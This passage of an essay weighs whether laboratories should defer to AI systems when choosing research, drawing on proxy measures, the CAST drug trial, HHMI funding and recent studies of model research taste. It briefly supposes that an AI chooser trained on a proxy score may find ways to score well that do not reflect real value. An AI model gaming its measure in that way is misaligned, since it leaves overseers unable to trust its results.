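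Now suppose the system searches a much wider set of designs. Some do well for reasons unrelated to long life, such as a coating that lasts 300 charges and then peels off. If this raises the variance of the noise to 15, the correlation falls to 0.25, and the same 4 points are worth only 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the laboratory still used the old correlation, it would overestimate the benefit fourfold. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. AI choosers trained on citations face the same problem.

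A proxy is also less useful for choosing among finalists. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the eventual result and the laboratory keeps only the top tenth of candidates by proxy score, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.23, because those candidates have similar scores.

A proxy is sometimes misleading for the most valuable projects. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) studied 773,311 articles from 2001. They counted an article as novel if its references paired journals that no article since 1980 had cited together, and as highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for the number and unlikeliness of those pairs. After 14 years, the odds that a highly novel article was among the most cited 1% in its field were about 40% higher than for an article with no new pairs. But when they counted less than three years of citations, highly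 novel articles were less likely to be among the most cited 1%.

One highly novel paper from 2004 described a microscope that repeatedly images a block of brain tissue and then shaves off a thin slice. The method has helped researchers map connections between neurons, but the paper wasn't among the most cited 1% in biology until 2012. A funder that ranked choosers by citations after two years would tend to reject the ones that picked work like this. The funder would avoid some failures too, because highly novel articles were also more likely to end up among the least cited 10%.

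### When the proxy improved and patients died

Doctors call a proxy for a patient's health a surrogate endpoint, and the best-known warning about surrogate endpoints comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs helped patients survive.

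The researchers checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo, so the proxy had improved in everyone who went on to take the drug. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmias caused about two-thirds of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives one-year survival as 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they went on to test a third drug, moricizine, in higher-risk patients. They later stopped that trial early too.

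The correlation between extra beats and death was real, so the ρ·d formula would have predicted a benefit from suppressing the beats. But the correlation came from comparing patients with each other, and a drug can affect survival in ways that don't show up in the number of extra beats. If suppressing the beats had saved one patient in a hundred, the drugs must have killed nearly six in a hundred in some other way to produce the difference in deaths.

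In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates, which is that the surrogate should account for the whole effect of the treatment:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In other words, once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve their prediction. The extra beats in CAST failed this test badly. For a research chooser, the equivalent is

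P(payoff | proxy score, system's pick) = P(payoff | proxy score, experts' pick)

The battery laboratory could take old cells that did equally well in the wear test and check whether the system's picks lasted as long as the experts' picks. If the system's picks wore out sooner, some of its success in the test had nothing to do with durability.

No amount of data can prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, so statisticians now often check instead whether, across many trials, the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. In 2005 Daniel Sargent and colleagues did this for chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, using 18 trials with more than 20,000 patients. A treatment's effect on how many patients were alive and free of cancer after three years closely predicted its effect on how many were alive after five. Later trials of similar treatments could therefore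 report results two years earlier.

But the researchers could establish this only because the 18 trials had already followed patients for five years. A proxy for research needs the same kind of long-term data, and data from projects that people chose aren't enough. A good wear test might go with a long life when experts pick the cells, but the relationship may be weaker when the cells are picked by a system trained on the wear test. Following a few hundred of the system's own picks to the end would show how strong the relationship is for that system, but not necessarily for a new version, which may have found other ways to score well.

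### Backing people on their records

Funders of human scientists also wait a long time for results, and some back people with good records and give them time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, appoints biologists for a renewable term (five years in the 1990s, now seven), lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly pays for specified projects, with short review cycles and little tolerance for failure.

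In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists from the two programmes. According to Slate, the HHMI investigators in the study were appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, so in a simple comparison their talent would look like an effect of the programme. Azoulay and colleagues therefore chose NIH-funded scientists with similar accomplishments, and gave more weight to those whose early careers made them likely candidates for HHMI. They also compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. For example, if the HHMI group went from two highly cited papers a year to five, and the NIH group from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers a year.

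HHMI investigators published an estimated 40% more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often, and published more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and the weighting can only correct for differences that the researchers could measure. An interviewer at HHMI may have noticed promise that didn't show in a publication list. The investigators also got generous funding and a prestigious title, and the title alone might have attracted citations. Most importantly, the comparison group had strong track records too, so the study compared two ways of funding such scientists and did not test whether records predict success better than proposals do. Its results therefore support being patient with scientists more than they support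 deferring to their judgment.

The HHMI approach also depends on the scientist still being there when the results come in. Someone appointed in 1993 had much the same habits and abilities five years later, whereas an AI system may have gone through several versions in that time. HHMI also doesn't rely on the record alone, because its reviewers question investigators about their work before renewing them.

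### Faster tests of slow choices

Stage-by-stage forecasts make bluffing harder and also let the laboratory check some predictions early. For the solid cell, the system might give an 80% chance of passing the wear test, then a 70% chance of surviving a year of heat and cold, then a 50% chance of lasting ten years on the road. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. Within two years the laboratory could check the wear and temperature forecasts for many cells, but not the ten-year forecast. If the true chance of lasting ten years after passing both tests were 10%, the overall chance would be under 6%, and the laboratory couldn't tell this from the accuracy of the early forecasts.

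Another check can be done before any final results arrive. A good forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they may state next year, because a forecaster who expects to lower a forecast later has a reason to lower it now. If the system gave 30 projects an average chance of 60% at the start but 45% a year later, its early forecasts were probably too high, unless some common setback had hit all the projects. The check needs the same version of the system both times. It can't show that a forecaster is any good, because a system that never changed its forecasts would pass.

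A more ambitious method is to replay old decisions. The laboratory could give the system shortlists from 2012, along with what people knew at the time, and compare its picks with what has happened since. In principle, the laboratory could collect 150 choices with ten-year outcomes in an afternoon.

The difficulty is leakage, which happens when a chooser has access to information from after the date of the decision. A language model's training data runs up to a date called its knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff is in 2026, the model may simply remember which battery materials succeeded. Suppose it knows the answer for one shortlist in five and guesses between two options on the rest. Its hit rate will be

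0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

which is the same as the hit rate of a chooser with real skill that needs 150 choices to detect.

Telling the model to ignore everything after 2012 isn't a reliable fix, because nobody can check that it has done so. A developer could train a new model only on text from before 2012, but the track record would then belong to that model, not the one the laboratory wants to use. Later knowledge could still get in, because some web pages with old dates contain recent edits, and whoever compiles the shortlists today is more likely to include an option that later became famous. The developer also knows how the projects turned out, and may keep adjusting the instructions until the picks look good.

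The laboratory can look for leakage by comparing the model's hit rate on projects that finished before the cutoff with its rate on projects that finished after. A much lower rate after the cutoff would suggest that the model had been remembering answers. Projects already under way at the cutoff are especially useful because the laboratory doesn't have to wait as long for their results. If a project started in 2022 and ends in 2027, a model with a 2026 cutoff can't know the outcome, and the laboratory would wait only one year for a five-year result. The model may still have read about the project's progress, so any experts it is compared with should have the same information.

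The most cautious option is to follow unexplained choices only on questions that get quick answers. A machine-learning group that makes 300 choices a year, each with a result within a month, could judge the model making them in about seven months. Several other models would probably have led Epoch AI's index by then, but the group could feasibly repeat the test on a new one.

This option might change what the group works on, because managers may be tempted to move money to quick projects once the system has an impressive record on them. That record doesn't show that quick projects are worth more than slow ones, and the findings on novel papers suggest that the group would lose some of its best work if it moved the money. It can prevent this by setting aside part of the budget for slow projects beforehand.

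A slow project may also be able to start with a question that can be answered quickly. The battery laboratory could first test whether the solid survives 200 charges, then use those measurements to decide whether to pay for the next three years.

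## What record AI systems have in choosing research

Researchers usually test how well AI systems choose research by asking them to predict something already on record, such as which of two papers received more citations, or by comparing their choices with those of experts. They rarely wait years to see whether the chosen projects succeed. The best results come from models trained to make one such prediction. General-purpose models mostly do worse, and on several tests they barely beat guessing.

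Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question, so many researchers running these tests ask about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count the pair only if the model is right both times. A model that guesses separately each time will score about 25%, but one that picks an option at random and chooses it again after the swap will score about 50%. A score of 45% therefore doesn't show whether the model has any skill.

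### Predicting citations

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 training pairs from papers published up to 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. The researchers trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts, then tested them on 1,000 other pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The best model was right on 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training.

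The trained model did equally well (83.1%) on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its training period. To test performance in unfamiliar fields, Tong and colleagues trained another version on computer science alone. It scored 83.3% in mathematics and 70.9% in physics, but the general model they started with had already scored 79.9% and 64.4%, so most of the new version's ability in those fields came from that model.

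They also checked whether the models were just recognizing well-known research groups or popular topics. When both papers in a pair came from the same academic or covered very similar topics, the trained models still beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 points.

The main results include no human researchers, so they don't show that a laboratory would do better by following the model than its staff. The papers from 2025 also had little time to collect citations, and highly novel papers tend to gather citations slowly at first.

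Tong and colleagues then trained a model to propose ideas, using a citation model as the judge. Three other language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But nobody carried out the ideas, so this result shows only that language models preferred them.

### Predicting where work gets published

Gong and colleagues compared their models with experts in management research. The test used 120 short pitches based on articles published after June 2025, with 30 from each of four journal tiers, so guessing would score 25%.

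| Who sorted the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| 48 editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| The same editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| 11 leading general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |

The votes leave out pitches on which the panel tied, which for the editors was 31 of the 120.

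The model clearly beat the experts, but it had the advantage of learning from 4,479 pitches labelled with the correct tier. The editors had to work out for themselves where one tier ended and the next began. The general-purpose models had the same difficulty, and they did much better when they only had to compare two pitches. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time, though it had put only 38.8% of pitches in the correct tier. A trained model scored 84.3% on the same pairs. The editors might also have closed some of the gap on pairs, since they agreed more on the order of the pitches than on their tiers.

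When models were trained separately for each of eight social sciences, the best models' accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Skill learned in one field carried over poorly to others, and the management models averaged at most 37.9% in the other seven fields. Models trained on older work also did worse. A model trained on management journals from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, while the same model trained on newer issues scored 58.3%.

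The trained models' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. They were right 94.6% of the time on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, averaged across the eight fields. The probabilities GPT-5.5 gave without special training were off by about 63 percentage points on average. Gong and colleagues suggest using trained models to sort the clear cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers.

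All the pitches came from work that a journal had accepted, so the test can't show whether a model would identify a project that will fail and never reach a journal, which is a large part of what a funder needs to know.

### Predicting experimental results

A benchmark score at least shows whether a method worked. In 2025, Wen and colleagues built a system to predict which of two research ideas would score better, combining a trained version of GPT-4.1 with a search for related papers. On ideas about language processing, it picked the better one 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. On the 33 comparisons of unpublished ideas, it was right 21 times (63.6%), one short of the number needed to show it did better than chance.

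Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, which scored 77.1% on 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 and about 20% for the same model before training. On Wen and colleagues' collection of pairs, a version of their model that gives reasons scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without further training but with access to related papers.

Nearly all the model's training concerned language processing, but Mule and colleagues also tested it on 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. It scored 45.7%, the version that gives reasons 49.1%, and GPT-5 46.0%. Random guessing could have done as well, provided the guesses were consistent.

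The trained models also tended to pick the newer idea when the gap between the two results was large, even though the descriptions contained no dates. This tendency helps on old leaderboards, where later methods usually score higher, but it wouldn't help a laboratory choose between two ideas its staff had in the same week.

### Agreeing with researchers

Some research produces no score that a model could learn to predict. Much AI safety research, for example, concerns the dangers of systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which proposals are better.

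Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Part of the reason was that one of the two had misread the proposal, which happened in 17% of disagreements. After the discussions, the figure was 68% for preferences that a researcher felt strongly about.

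Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with the first researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so Fable 5 only just beat chance and the models' ranking means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on other tests, scored close to chance.

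Some of the gap may be fixable. Researchers and models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its original question, but the models still did. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

The selection removed most of the difficult pairs, so the researchers' 77% doesn't measure how well they judge research in general. It doesn't measure correctness either, because a model would score lower for noticing a flaw that all ten researchers had missed.

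*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on projects from 19 recent machine-learning papers. Each model read a project's goal and results, then chose between two possible next steps, one suggested by the project's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. Across 80 such pairs, each shown in both orders, the models chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs. Always choosing the option whose text was more similar to the project's description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs, more than any model did.

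In a small pilot, people chose the authors' suggestion in 61.1% of 95 answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so this figure can't be compared with the models'. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' suggestions as correct. The study's most useful finding for a laboratory may be that the models often disagreed with the authors in the same way. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models chose the other option in both orders. A laboratory that asks several models for advice may therefore get less independent confirmation than it expects.

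### Writing proposals of their own

The tests so far gave the model a short list to choose from. In *IdeaTaste*, six models had to come up with the directions themselves. They wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, using only literature published by the end of 2025. The researchers then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

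Another language model broke each idea into parts, such as its problem, motivation and approach, and checked whether a similar document had the same parts. The 2026 papers don't closely resemble each other, so the researchers used the overlap among them as the human level. The AI proposals reached only 18% of that level. They matched human papers on the problem and the motivation far more often than on the approach or the plan. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't come close to closing the gap.

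Matching human ideas is a poor guide to quality, though. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

The reviews are better evidence. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On average, they rated the papers' chance of success at 71 out of 100 and the proposals' at 50. The gap in presentation scores was only 4 points. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, at 47, which counts against the hope that the models were finding good ideas people had overlooked.

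However, the human papers came from projects that people had finished and chosen to publish, while the AI proposals had not been filtered this way. The reviewers were only predicting success, and any prejudice against AI could have affected their ratings, since they guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers.

### Choosing the next step in real work

Anthropic compared Claude with its own researchers on decisions the researchers had made. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then showed several Claude models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned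 out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

Across 129 such moments, when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

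The two results together give a rough idea of what would happen if Claude made every decision. Suppose a share b of the researcher's moves are detours and the rest are strong. Claude would have the better suggestion in a share

0.64b + 0.20(1 − b)

of cases, which is more than half only if b is above 68%. Few researchers choose badly that often. The sum is crude, since many moves are neither detours nor strong and a single bad detour can cost more than several small improvements save. Still, it suggests that Claude would be more useful as a second opinion when a session seems to be going wrong than as a replacement for the researcher's judgment.

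These choices are also small. Deciding which setting to check next is much more like adjusting the furnace temperature than choosing the solid cell.

### How much choosing people have delegated

AI companies have delegated much more of the work of doing research to AI than of choosing what to research. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, but that people were still better at choosing which problems matter.

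In one project, people chose the problem and how to score it, and the company let Claude choose nearly everything else. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents, which proposed and tested their own ideas over a combined 800 hours, closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

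Delegation has increased since then. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these percentages. Claude could also lead a piece of work without having decided that it was worth doing. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities".

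### The results and the four premises

The table sets each result against the first three premises of the argument for deference.

| Test | Does it beat the baseline? | Does the record carry over? | What does the score measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 82.7%, against 69.7% untrained; no human comparison | Yes to 2025 papers; 71% to 83% in new fields, mostly from general ability | A proxy: citations |
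| Gong and colleagues | 59.2%, against 41.6% for the editors' vote | Weaker with older training data; poor in other fields | A proxy: journal tier |
| Wen and colleagues | 64.4%, against 48.9% for experts | 21 of 33 on unpublished ideas, one short of the 5% standard | A proxy: experimental results |
| Mule and colleagues | 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5; no human comparison | Well to another set of pairs; perhaps no better than guessing in other areas | A proxy: benchmark results |
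| Baig and colleagues | No: 60%, against 77% for researchers | Not tested | Agreement with researchers |
| Trehan and Chopra | No: at most 67.5%, against 80% for a simple rule | Not tested | Agreement with authors |
| *IdeaTaste* | No: 18% of the human level on ideas | Low in all four areas | Similarity to later papers, and reviewers' opinions |
| Anthropic's next steps | 64% when the researcher chose badly; about 20% when the researcher chose well | Not tested outside the company | Another Claude model's opinion |

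None of these studies tested the fourth premise, that the possible loss is limited. The models mostly made their choices on paper, where a bad choice did no harm, so the results provide no evidence of how often following their advice would lead to a serious accident.

None of these studies followed research directions that people had pursued on an AI's advice to see whether they succeeded. Wen and colleagues came fairly close, because researchers built and tested the unpublished ideas, but they did so to check the predictions. Anthropic's agents pursued their own ideas and got a measured result, but that was a single project with a quick numerical score, and the difficulty with full-scale models shows how a high score can overstate the benefit.

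### The optimists' and the sceptics' readings

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may learn research taste the way they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a while. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months fits that view, as does Fable 5's improvement when it had more time to reason. The training results also support it. Training Gong and colleagues' models for all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours of processor time. If such cheap training can make a small model outperform the leading general ones, general models may lack the right examples more than any deeper ability.

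The optimists also have an argument that doesn't depend on taste. Anthropic says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with major new ideas arriving years apart. If Claude does nearly all of that work, each researcher can pursue many more directions, and research speeds up even if people still choose every one. This argument for delegating the work is plausible, but it doesn't address whether the laboratory should delegate the choice of what to research.

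Sceptics can reply that the trained models have learned what scientific communities reward. Gong and colleagues accept that such models may inherit a bias towards incremental work, which could lead a laboratory away from its most valuable options. Sceptics can also point out that general progress in AI hasn't reliably brought better research taste. Opus 5 scored near chance on the safety proposals, and in *IdeaTaste* the two oldest models matched more human ideas than the four newer ones, even though the newer ones might have seen the 2026 papers during training.

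The safety researchers at first agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the sceptics' case is weaker when it relies on AI systems disagreeing with people. Their case is stronger for unfamiliar problems, because the models that beat experts had trained on thousands of similar cases. A laboratory with hundreds of additives to rank could reasonably train a system on its past results and expect it to help. Nobody has such a collection of examples for the solid cell.
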